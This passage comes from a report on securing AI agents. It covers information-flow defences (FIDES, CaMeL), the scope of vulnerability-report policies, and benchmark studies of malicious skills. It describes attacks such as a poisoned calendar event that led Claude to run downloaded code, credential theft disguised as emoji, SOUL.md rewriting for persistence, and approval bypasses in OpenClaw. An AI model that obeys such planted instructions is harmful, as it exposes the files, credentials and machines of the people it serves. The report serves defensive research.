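2. If the new label is more restrictive than that of the agent's context, the platform stores the data in a variable and shows the main model, called the planner, only the variable's name.
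3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a second, "quarantined" model to process the contents. That model has no tools, so a planted instruction can affect only the text it writes. The platform puts this text in a new variable with the combined label.
4. The planner may inspect a variable directly, but its context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what it can do afterwards.
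5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the operator's policy and blocks the call if they don't comply.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers).

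### Two emails and a summary

In this invented example, the wholesaler's owner asks the agent to summarise two emails about a flour order and send the summary to the bookkeeper. The warehouse manager wrote the first email. The second came from the supplier, but someone broke into the supplier's account and added an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. The platform uses each email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it.

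| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Warehouse manager's email | Trusted | Owner, bookkeeper, warehouse manager |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Owner, bookkeeper, supplier |
| Summary of both emails | Untrusted | Owner, bookkeeper |

An ordinary agent would read both emails itself, so its context would become untrusted. If the model then followed the planted instruction, the platform would refuse the call under both policies, because the context is untrusted and the outsider isn't a permitted reader. But the first policy would also stop the agent from sending the summary to the bookkeeper.

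FIDES puts both emails into variables, and the quarantined model writes the summary. The planner has seen only the owner's request and variable names, so its decision to write to the bookkeeper is still trusted. The operator's policy requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message. The bookkeeper is allowed to read both emails, so the platform sends the summary.

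If the owner had asked the agent to send it to the warehouse manager, the second policy would have blocked the call because the manager was not a recipient of the supplier's email. The owner may have meant to share it, so an operator can let a trusted request override the list of readers.

The intruder can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, and the bookkeeper would receive it. An operator could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of suppliers' emails.

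Some tasks depend on what an email says. If the owner wants a meeting in the calendar only when somebody has asked for one, the planner has to find out whether anyone has. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because a single bit can't carry a planted instruction. This resembles Lampson's advice to limit a channel that is too costly to close. (The intruder can still choose the bit, and so cause an unwanted meeting.)

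### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with planted instructions for the attack tests. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's own grader still counted three against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after examining them by hand. They didn't count attacks that only altered text, such as the misleading summary above, or actions that the policy allowed.

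The checks made agents less useful. This table gives the share of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

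FIDES also tracks only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves. For example, an agent might email the warehouse only when an order exceeds £10,000. Anyone who sees that an email went out learns something about the order, whatever the email says. Costa and colleagues leave such implicit flows uncontrolled because stopping them would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 implicit flows and found that it missed 23. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, missed three.

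FIDES has another gap that ForcedLeak would have exploited. By default, it checks tool calls but treats the agent's answer to the user as harmless. In ForcedLeak, the answer contained the image that carried the data out. Costa and colleagues say the platform can check answers too, and it clearly should if the user's interface loads images from the web.

### How CaMeL separates planning from data

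Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models, as FIDES does. The planner works from the user's request and cannot read untrusted results, which are kept in variables. A quarantined model can extract details from them, such as an address or a date. Before calling a tool, CaMeL checks the flow of data against a policy.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner may look inside a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. CaMeL can therefore handle "send the report to the address in this email", but not "do whatever this email asks", because the planner would have to read the email to know which tools to use. Citing the original papers on both systems, Kolluri and colleagues report that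 defences of this kind reduce completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes a different part of the two-model design by letting the quarantined model call tools, which it usually cannot do. After the model has read something untrusted, its labels restrict which calls it can make.

### From research to products

Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, but it is still experimental, available only in Python, and off by default. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks its context as private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data. The platform therefore blocks the comment or asks a person, depending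 on the settings. Developers can also run the system without blocking anything to see what it would have blocked.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier tests were unfair to information-flow control. Those tests gave the protected agent no human help and compared it with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, people make unprotected agents ask for approval before doing anything important. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals, with no loss in completed tasks.

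The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so it can avoid calls the platform would block. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

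A user who endorses a long email without noticing a planted sentence gives that sentence the user's authority. These figures don't measure that risk, because the tests were run without attacks and on the assumption that the user would approve.

### Do labels spread until useful work stops?

Once an agent reads something labelled secret or untrusted, everything it writes afterwards gets the same label, even text unrelated to the source. This is called label creep. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the data had not influenced the output. Microsoft acknowledges the problem too. If a stranger's bug report enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

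Operators can reduce label creep by dividing the work between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because agents that relayed messages also picked up the labels. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Using more agents reduced the spread but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

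In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid attaching unnecessary labels. Their tool uses the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information between parts of the text, to estimate which inputs the output used. When they set it to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

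This is promising, but it replaces a firm rule with a statistical one. The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used for calibration. An attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Such a tool would suit low-risk actions like drafting a reply, with the strict rule kept for payments.

### Who labels the data?

A policy check relies on accurate labels. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but it requires knowing every place an attack could come from, and a real operator doesn't have that information.

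Software can produce many labels automatically. An email's sender and recipients suggest who may read it, and mail servers can often verify the sender's address. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes taking labels from contact lists and from the access lists that file systems already keep, or letting the people the data is about set them. Labelling by source is much less work than labelling each document. For example, the wholesaler could mark all order notes as untrusted with one setting.

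Existing access lists can be wrong, though, and labels generated from them automatically will repeat the errors. Labels can also be missing. Microsoft's framework cautiously treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, but it also treats that output as public. If a developer forgets to label the payroll tool, a rule against posting private data won't stop the agent from posting salaries. Developers can change the default to private, and probably should on a platform that handles mostly private records.

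*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses how much text one label should cover. A single label for a whole web page is simple, but one stranger's comment makes the entire page untrusted. Labeling smaller pieces of text separately avoids this, but only until the model combines them in its answer.

### What if a permitted recipient is the wrong one?

Labels can catch some mistakes that a list of approved recipients would miss, such as emailing the owner's password file to a bookkeeper who is approved to receive invoices. They don't help when the recipient is allowed to read the data but shouldn't receive it now. For example, if the bookkeeper is allowed to see a draft redundancy plan, labels won't stop the agent from attaching it to a routine summary for the bookkeeper, even if the owner doesn't want it sent.

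The party behind a recipient's name can also change, as happened with the expired domain in ForcedLeak. Someone has to check periodically that each name still belongs to the intended party.

Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but deliberately don't let them permanently lower a secret document's confidentiality. They argue that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each call. For the redundancy plan, the owner would need to see the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. The platform has to be configured to prompt the owner, because an email to a permitted reader complies with the policy and would otherwise go out without approval.

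## What counts as a breach?

If the agent emails the wholesaler's price list to a competitor, the owner will call it a breach. The platform's developers may disagree, because they judge a vulnerability report by whether one of their promises failed, and they may never have promised to control whom the agent emails.

The developers' verdict on a report affects every operator. If they accept it, they usually fix the flaw and publish an advisory listing the affected versions. OpenClaw, under its security programme, aims to answer a critical report within 24 hours and fix the flaw within seven days. When developers reject a report, the behaviour usually stays, and most operators never hear about it.

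### What must a report show?

Under OpenClaw's security policy, a reporter must reproduce the attack on a current version and show harm "tied to OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries". The reporter must also confirm that the attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway, explain why none of the policy's exclusions applies, and suggest a fix. The developers say that requiring a suggested fix filters out reports from scanners and AI tools that flag problems without understanding them.

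Nous Research likewise wants to know which boundary an attack on Hermes crosses. It accepts four kinds of report:

- An attacker's code gets out of the isolation that the operator set up.
- Somebody who isn't authorised gives the agent work, receives its output or answers an approval request.
- Credentials leak through a mechanism that should have protected them.
- Hermes behaves contrary to its documentation or to an operator's reasonable expectations.

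The fourth kind could cover almost any unpleasant surprise, but a list of exclusions narrows it.

Both policies exclude prompt injection by itself, malicious behaviour by a plugin that the operator installed, and tricks that only get past a heuristic check. These exclusions follow from the developers' stated trust assumptions, so a reporter who demonstrates one of these problems tells them nothing new.

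Prompt injection counts as a breach if the manipulated model then gets past a boundary such as the sandbox. OpenClaw's current policy excludes only injection attacks that don't get past a boundary. A February 2026 version listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification. Read literally, that version would have excluded the configuration flaw that let a manipulated model rewrite the gateway's settings. The developers later accepted that flaw and rated it "high".

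Nous Research adds that an excluded problem may still be worth reporting. For example, it welcomes better patterns for its approval check as ordinary public issues, but it doesn't publish advisories for them.

### Six cases under two policies

The verdicts in this table come from applying the written policies to invented cases, so the developers might decide some of them differently.

| Case | A vulnerability in OpenClaw? | A vulnerability in Hermes? |
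|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger's email gets the agent to send the price list to a competitor | No, the agent may read and send mail | No, this is injection alone |
| 2. An accounting plugin that the owner installed uploads the customer list | No, the plugin is trusted | No, the owner should have reviewed it |
| 3. A disguised command deletes files without the approval that the owner requires | Usually yes, if it bypasses the approval rule | No, the approval check is a heuristic |
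| 4. A web page takes control of the agent through the owner's browser | Yes, it bypasses authentication | Yes, an unauthorised caller gives the agent work |
| 5. A warehouse assistant who may message the agent reads the owner's session | No, they share one trust boundary | Unclear |
| 6. A planted note leads a sandboxed agent to read a file outside its sandbox | Yes, the sandbox failed | Yes, the isolation failed |

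Cases 1 and 6 both start with a stranger's text. In case 1, every check returns the result the owner's settings call for, but in case 6 the sandbox lets through something it should have stopped. Case 2 would be classified differently if the plugin had loaded without the owner's permission, or if a bug in the installer had hidden what the owner was installing.

Case 3 is the clearest disagreement between the two policies. OpenClaw's policy lists approvals among its security boundaries, so a command that runs without a required approval should qualify as a breach. A report does not qualify if it shows only that OpenClaw's warnings flag a disguised command in one place and miss it in another, or that an approved script imports something harmful. Approvals are off by default, so a default installation has none to bypass. Elsewhere, the same policy calls approvals "guardrails" against accidental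 commands, so borderline reports could be disputed.

OpenClaw has fixed two real flaws like case 4. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) describes how the gateway's control page accepted a server address from a link without checking it, then sent the owner's access token to that server. An attacker with the token could turn off approvals and make commands run on the host instead of in the container. Mav Levin, who found the flaw, pointed out that the sandbox was designed to contain a manipulated model, though users might expect it to limit the damage from this attack too. It does little against someone who can log in as the operator and switch it off.

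The other flaw, ClawJacked, let a web page connect to the gateway on the visitor's computer. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), the page could guess the password without limit because the gateway didn't restrict attempts from the same machine. The page could then register as a trusted device without the owner seeing a prompt. The developers released a fix in less than 24 hours. Oasis Security, which found the flaw, stressed that the attack needed no plugin or other extension, so the operator's choice of software was not to blame.

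A third flaw shows how fine the distinction can be. Strangers who could reach a gateway over the internet could write text into its logs, which the agent reads when it troubleshoots. The developers fixed this even though the likely result was only prompt injection. It presumably differs from case 1 because the owner wants strangers to be able to send email but has no reason to let them write to the logs.

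It is unclear whether Case 5 counts as a breach for Hermes. Nous Research trusts all approved callers equally, but it also promises to keep their sessions apart and accepts reports of behaviour that contradicts its documentation.

### Is a critical risk always a reportable flaw?

OpenClaw's documents seem inconsistent about prompt injection. The security programme covers the whole project, including third-party plugins and ClawHub skills, and its page states that "Nothing is out of scope." The threat model rates direct prompt injection a critical risk even with existing defences, because OpenClaw detects such attacks but doesn't block them. However, the reporting policy excludes injection unless it leads to a boundary bypass.

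In the programme, "scope" means everything the security team intends to study, while in the policy it means what the developers will treat as a vulnerability. The threat model defers to the policy on what counts as a vulnerability, so the documents don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who read only the programme page would reasonably expect the developers to accept a report of prompt injection.

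A reportable flaw is a defence that doesn't work as its developers intended, while a residual risk is harm that remains possible even when every defence does. Developers can repair a flaw and tell operators which version to install, but no version of OpenClaw makes the model immune to manipulation by a stranger's email. That risk still belongs in the threat model, because operators can reduce it by turning on the sandbox or removing the mail tool, and developers can plan new defences.

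A new defence can turn a residual risk into a reportable flaw. OpenClaw's threat model recommends asking the user to confirm messages to new recipients. If the developers built that confirmation and promised that the model couldn't skip it, an unconfirmed email to the competitor would break the promise, and case 1 would become a vulnerability.

The threat model's risk matrix rates three threats critical: direct prompt injection, malicious skills on ClawHub, and skills that steal credentials. The reporting policy would probably exclude most reports of all three. A skill runs with the agent's privileges and without its own sandbox, so it can often steal credentials without crossing a boundary. The critical ratings and the exclusions are consistent, because the risk is greatest where the platform has no boundary for an attacker to bypass.

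A good audit result doesn't mean the largest risks are gone. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical. In several, permissions didn't carry over from one step of a request to the next, or the system checked one resource and then acted on another. The developers have fixed everything that needed action, but a stranger can still use an email to get the model to misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

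A more troubling inconsistency is in the defaults. OpenClaw's programme page says the platform refuses commands that aren't on an allowlist and asks the user to approve them. The *Security trust model* gives the opposite default for a single trusted operator, and OpenClaw doesn't consider the lack of prompts a vulnerability by itself. A researcher who relied on the first page could report a missing protection, and the developers could reject the report by citing the second. Nous Research's rule about documentation seems better here, because an operator who believed the first page would be running without a protection they thought they had.

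### Do the exclusions leave out the commonest harms?

Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from OpenClaw's developers, who write that most failures are "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Their policy usually excludes such failures. Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes an attack in which claims from untrusted emails reached memory files that the policy treats as the operator's own, and the agent then forwarded the victim's new mail. The attack exposes the same mail whether or not it crosses a documented boundary.

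In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a reply to critics on the project's blog, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, argues that maintainers need a way to distinguish "a real boundary violation" from the platform working as intended. Maintainers can cite the policy when they close a report. By April 30, 2026, OpenClaw had received 1,309 security advisories in less than four months. The developers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They had rejected 95 of the 109 marked critical, including some that reported only that plugins run code or that someone who already has the access token can cause harm.

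These figures show how much work bad reports create, but they aren't evidence that the policy defines a breach correctly, because the developers used that policy to decide which reports were invalid.

Steinberger's argument is convincing as a rule for sorting reports. If a report doesn't name a broken promise, maintainers can't tell what would count as a fix. But the rule can't be used to settle whether the developers have promised enough, which critics are also asking.

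The same disagreement affects how people interpret tests. For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that they disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He is right that researchers should disclose their test settings, and testing an agent without guardrails reveals little about how well the guardrails work. But OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so that part of the researchers' setup was close to what many users have.

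In his talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argued that a severity score means little unless you know how people have set up the software. His example was a maximum-severity report about devices with reduced permissions, an arrangement he said people don't meaningfully use.

Outside vulnerability databases don't have to follow a developer's scope rules. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) records a flaw in Hermes's Skills Guard scanner and rates it 7.3 out of 10 ("high") on one version of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and 5.5 ("medium") on a newer version. The flaw appears to be a way to get past the scanner's patterns, which Nous Research's policy does not count as a vulnerability. An operator who checks software against such databases could therefore receive an alert about a protection that Nous Research never promised would hold.

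### Anthropic and the calendar event

Other vendors have rejected reports on similar grounds. In February 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions. These are MCP servers that users install from Anthropic's marketplace with one click, and they run on the user's computer with full privileges and no sandbox.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test that used a Google Calendar event called "Task Management". The event contained instructions to download code from a repository and run it. LayerX then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". Claude read the event and carried out the instructions using Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. LayerX calls this a zero-click attack, although the user does have to ask Claude to deal with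 the calendar.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. The company says the problem "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which local servers to run and what permissions to give them (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). A spokesperson added that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with any third-party software.

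LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. The company argues that text from a low-risk source such as a calendar should never reach a tool that can run commands without the user's explicit consent. Roy Paz, its principal researcher, wants vendors and users to agree on who is responsible for each layer of security. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The disagreement was over whether vendors should ship products with safe settings or customers' security chiefs should change the settings.

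OpenClaw and Nous Research would probably have rejected the report too, since the user had permitted both tools and no check failed. Anthropic's answer therefore fits common practice, but its advice about third-party software doesn't address this attack. Neither the calendar connector nor Desktop Commander was malicious, so a careful user could have reviewed both and still been vulnerable. The danger came from combining them, and permitting both tools isn't the same as permitting the agent to follow commands in calendar events. An information-flow system such as FIDES could make that distinction, but the agent would complete fewer tasks.

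### Nvidia and the sandbox that worked as configured

Nvidia gave a similar answer about NemoClaw, its sandboxed environment for OpenClaw. It said two attacks demonstrated by the security company Lasso were outside its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, published by bdtechtalks, describes both attacks. In one, a malicious software package led to the theft of a file of access keys, which left the sandbox disguised as a string of emojis. In the other, a planted text file made the agent rewrite its identity file, SOUL.md, so the attacker's instructions returned in every new session.

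Noy Pearl, a researcher at Lasso, replied that this argument works for a deterministic program but not for an agent whose behaviour depends on everything it reads. But an ordinary malicious program could also steal a file from a sandbox if it could read the file and connect to the internet. Nvidia can fairly say that the sandbox worked as promised, but operators need to know that the promise doesn't cover data they place inside it.

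Making SOUL.md read-only to the agent would prevent the second attack. Pearl acknowledges that many users want to tell their agent to update its own instructions, and that requiring a separate tool for this would make the agent slower and clumsier to use.

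## How well do the limits hold in tests and in use?

For an attack on an agent to do harm, the model has to attempt the harmful action and the platform has to let it through. Over a given set of attacks,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

How often agents attempt an attack depends on the model's resistance, and how often those attempts succeed depends on the platform's containment. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a defence, agents attempted the attack only about a quarter of the time, but every attempt succeeded. Anyone who saw only the overall success rate might have credited the platform with protection that came entirely from the model. A different model or a more persuasive skill could remove that protection.

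### AgentTrap: do agents follow a malicious skill?

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as editing a slide deck or drafting an email. In the malicious tasks, the harmful step is part of the installed skill's normal workflow. Ten of the malicious tasks use frequently downloaded malicious or unsafe skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular benign skills. The credentials were fake and the network was simulated.

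An attack counts as successful only if the run leaves evidence that the researchers specified in advance, such as an altered configuration file or data arriving at a mock server. A run counts as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and then refused or contained it.

Each model ran with a minimal set of tools ("plain"), and some also ran inside a commercial or open-source agent. The table gives some of the results, out of 91 malicious tasks.

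| Model | Set-up | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked or refused it | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GLM 5.1 | Plain | 73 | 10 | 8 |
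| Kimi K2.6 | Plain | 75 | 5 | 11 |

Attacks succeeded in between 19% and 82% of tasks. Refusals and successful attacks both nearly doubled when Sonnet ran in Claude Code, probably because agents got further with their tasks there and so met more of the attacks. Claude Code hardly changed how the models responded to attacks. Among runs that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal, the attack succeeded 36% of the time for plain Sonnet, 37% for Sonnet in Claude Code, and 96% for Haiku in both set-ups.

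Agents did best against easily recognizable attacks, such as hidden text. They did worst when a skill changed system files, configuration or MCP connections, because these changes resemble ordinary set-up work. This weakness matters because a configuration change can also expand what the agent is allowed to do next.

Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the standing instructions and memory file of an imaginary solo developer. Refusals in Claude Code fell from 56 to 52 and successful attacks from 33 to 31. The researchers take this as direct evidence that a user's environment affects security. That may well be true, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

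AgentTrap provides little evidence about containment, because the researchers replaced each product's own way of running commands with their own controlled version. The 64 successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI therefore don't show whether Codex's sandbox would have stopped them. The researchers also tested OpenClaw, but they draw no conclusions from those runs because it worked too unreliably with the chosen models. The results also don't measure the risk from a typical marketplace skill, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly across 16 kinds of harm, unlike real attacks.

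### When the operator turns approvals on

Wang and colleagues started from the code of 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes. Their program, TrustProbe, works in four steps:

1. It searches an agent's source code for routes by which text in a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. It found 1,566.
2. For each route, a language model writes a plausible skill with a unique marker in a field that an attacker would control.
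3. The agent runs with the skill installed. TrustProbe checks whether the marker reaches the operation by the predicted route, and revises the skill if it doesn't.
4. If the marker arrives, TrustProbe checks for actual harm, such as the disclosure of a test file.

TrustProbe confirmed 104 of these routes, or 6.6%. They included 49 that let a skill run commands of the attacker's choice, 27 that disclosed files and 22 that altered files. OpenClaw had 24 of the confirmed routes, OpenCode 17 and Hermes 16. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 100%, meaning that harm followed on every route where the marker had already arrived, not that every malicious skill worked.

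These first runs used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, with permissive settings and almost no sandboxing. Wang and colleagues call all 104 routes vulnerabilities, but OpenClaw's developers would probably reject most of the 24 in OpenClaw, because they expect an agent with approvals turned off to follow an installed skill's instructions.

The second round is more informative about containment. Eight of the agents had approval settings, and Wang and colleagues repeated 89 attacks with the strictest settings that still let the agent run unattended. Nobody was there to approve actions, so any that needed approval should have failed.

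| Agent | Attacks that worked with permissive settings | Attacks that still worked with strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |

In all, 31 attacks still worked, 22 of them against OpenClaw. In nine cases, the agent never consulted a rule that covered the action. Six of these were in Kimi Code CLI, which accepted the user's rules but didn't load them at startup. The other three were in OpenClaw, which checked its approval settings on two of its routes for running commands but not on the default local one. Both programs therefore failed Anderson's first requirement.

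In the other 22 cases, the approval system worked but didn't cover the action. OpenClaw's approvals apply to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files, and by default those tools can reach files outside the agent's workspace. This accounts for 19 cases. In Hermes, a rule that blocked every terminal command didn't stop the file-search tool from starting its own shell.

Under OpenClaw's own policy, the three unchecked commands look like a broken promise, while the 19 file cases are harm that its developers never promised to prevent. An operator who turns on the strictest approvals may not expect a skill to be able to read any file on the machine. (The tests used version 2026.5.6, so later releases may differ.)

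The good results need some caution too. Of the 58 attacks that stopped working, 40 left evidence that the platform had blocked them. The other 18 didn't happen again, perhaps because the model behaved differently. Hermes did well under a rule that forbids every terminal command, but few operators would accept that rule in daily use.

None of these tests used a properly configured sandbox. Failures nearly disappeared when researchers put an enforced check between the agent and the outside world, as with OBPE and RuntimeTickets. SkillGuard's permissions, which are less specific, stopped only about half of the attacks.

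### Does installing a skill make its text more persuasive?

Wang and colleagues also pasted the text of each successful skill into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way, and only one of the 24 against OpenClaw. When an attack failed, the agent usually approached the task differently or filled in different parameters rather than refusing. OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model to check the list of installed skills and follow any that match, which gives those skills the platform's endorsement.

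The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues chose the 104 attacks because they had worked as skills, and if the agent behaves differently from run to run, some would fail on a second attempt in any form. But a drop from 24 to one is hard to explain that way.

The researchers then installed 633 real skills without adding an attack. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation by one of the routes that TrustProbe had identified. This is normal behaviour for a useful skill, but an attacker who takes over the skill could exploit it with very little work. The researchers made small changes to copies of 15 of them, often replacing just a web address, and turned each into a working attack. In one case, the agent sent a full set of login credentials to the attacker's server.

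### How many skills on ClawHub are malicious?

Several groups have tried to count malicious skills. The security company Koi (2026) audited all of ClawHub when it was still small, as did Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, on behalf of Snyk, in *Technical Report* (2026). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) cover larger collections, and the skills in *MalSkills* come from seven marketplaces. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, published ClawHub's own verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

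| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher checked each finding |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Koi's continued scanning |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Researchers, who hadn't reviewed every flagged skill |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% | Researchers confirmed the cases |
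| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% | Researchers reviewed 620 flagged skills |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated review |

Much of the variation comes from copies. One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the first 341 malicious skills Koi found, many of which had the same name with a different random ending. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. These audits count uploads, so one attacker who uploads many copies can make a small marketplace look very dangerous. As ClawHub grew, the same number of uploads became a much smaller share of its skills.

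The dates of the studies also affect their counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included skills that ClawHub had already removed, and only eight of their 76 were still available when they published. Koc and colleagues used the latest public versions as of May 31, so their count presumably leaves out most of what ClawHub had removed by then.

The audits also define "malicious" differently. ClawHub gave that verdict to a skill that openly helps a browser get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, though the skill may not harm the person who installs it. ClawHub rated another 25,504 skills "suspicious", which means that someone should review them before trusting them. The two groups together make up 38% of the marketplace, but that figure includes skills that were only flagged for review.

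In Snyk's study, 1,467 skills (36.8%) had a security issue of any severity, which can be as minor as reading public web pages. The prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, and the researchers confirmed 76 malicious ones. The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) instead gives 1,467 "malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills.

### Why do scanners disagree?

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same ClawHub skills. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks mainly at a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 14 of them, although it flagged nearly half of the skills on ClawHub. Fifty of the 206 were flagged by none of the scanners, and ClawHub's review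 relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

The same scanners performed very differently elsewhere. VirusTotal flagged none of AgentTrap's 91 malicious skill packages, and SkillSpector caught nearly all the malicious skills in Gao and colleagues' test. This is probably because the attacks differed. Most of ClawHub's malicious skills involved known malware in the bundled files, while AgentTrap's attacks are new and often consist of plausible instructions. A model that Zhuang and colleagues prompted to review the skill files found 80 of the 91 malicious packages and wrongly flagged two of the 50 benign skills. The best of the other scanners they tried found 50 of the 91. Their model had an advantage, though, because they wrote its prompt and also designed the attacks.

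These audits show that a threat model should include malicious skill authors, but they don't measure how well a platform confines malicious skills. They also don't show how many people were harmed, and download figures are a poor guide to that because attackers can inflate them.

Containment would help more against some of these skills than others. Koi found a weather skill called rankaj that read the agent's file of access keys and sent it to an outside address. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the address would have stopped this. Many ClawHavoc skills instead asked the user to paste a command into the computer's own terminal, where the agent's tool policy and sandbox have no effect.

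### How many OpenClaw gateways are on the public internet?

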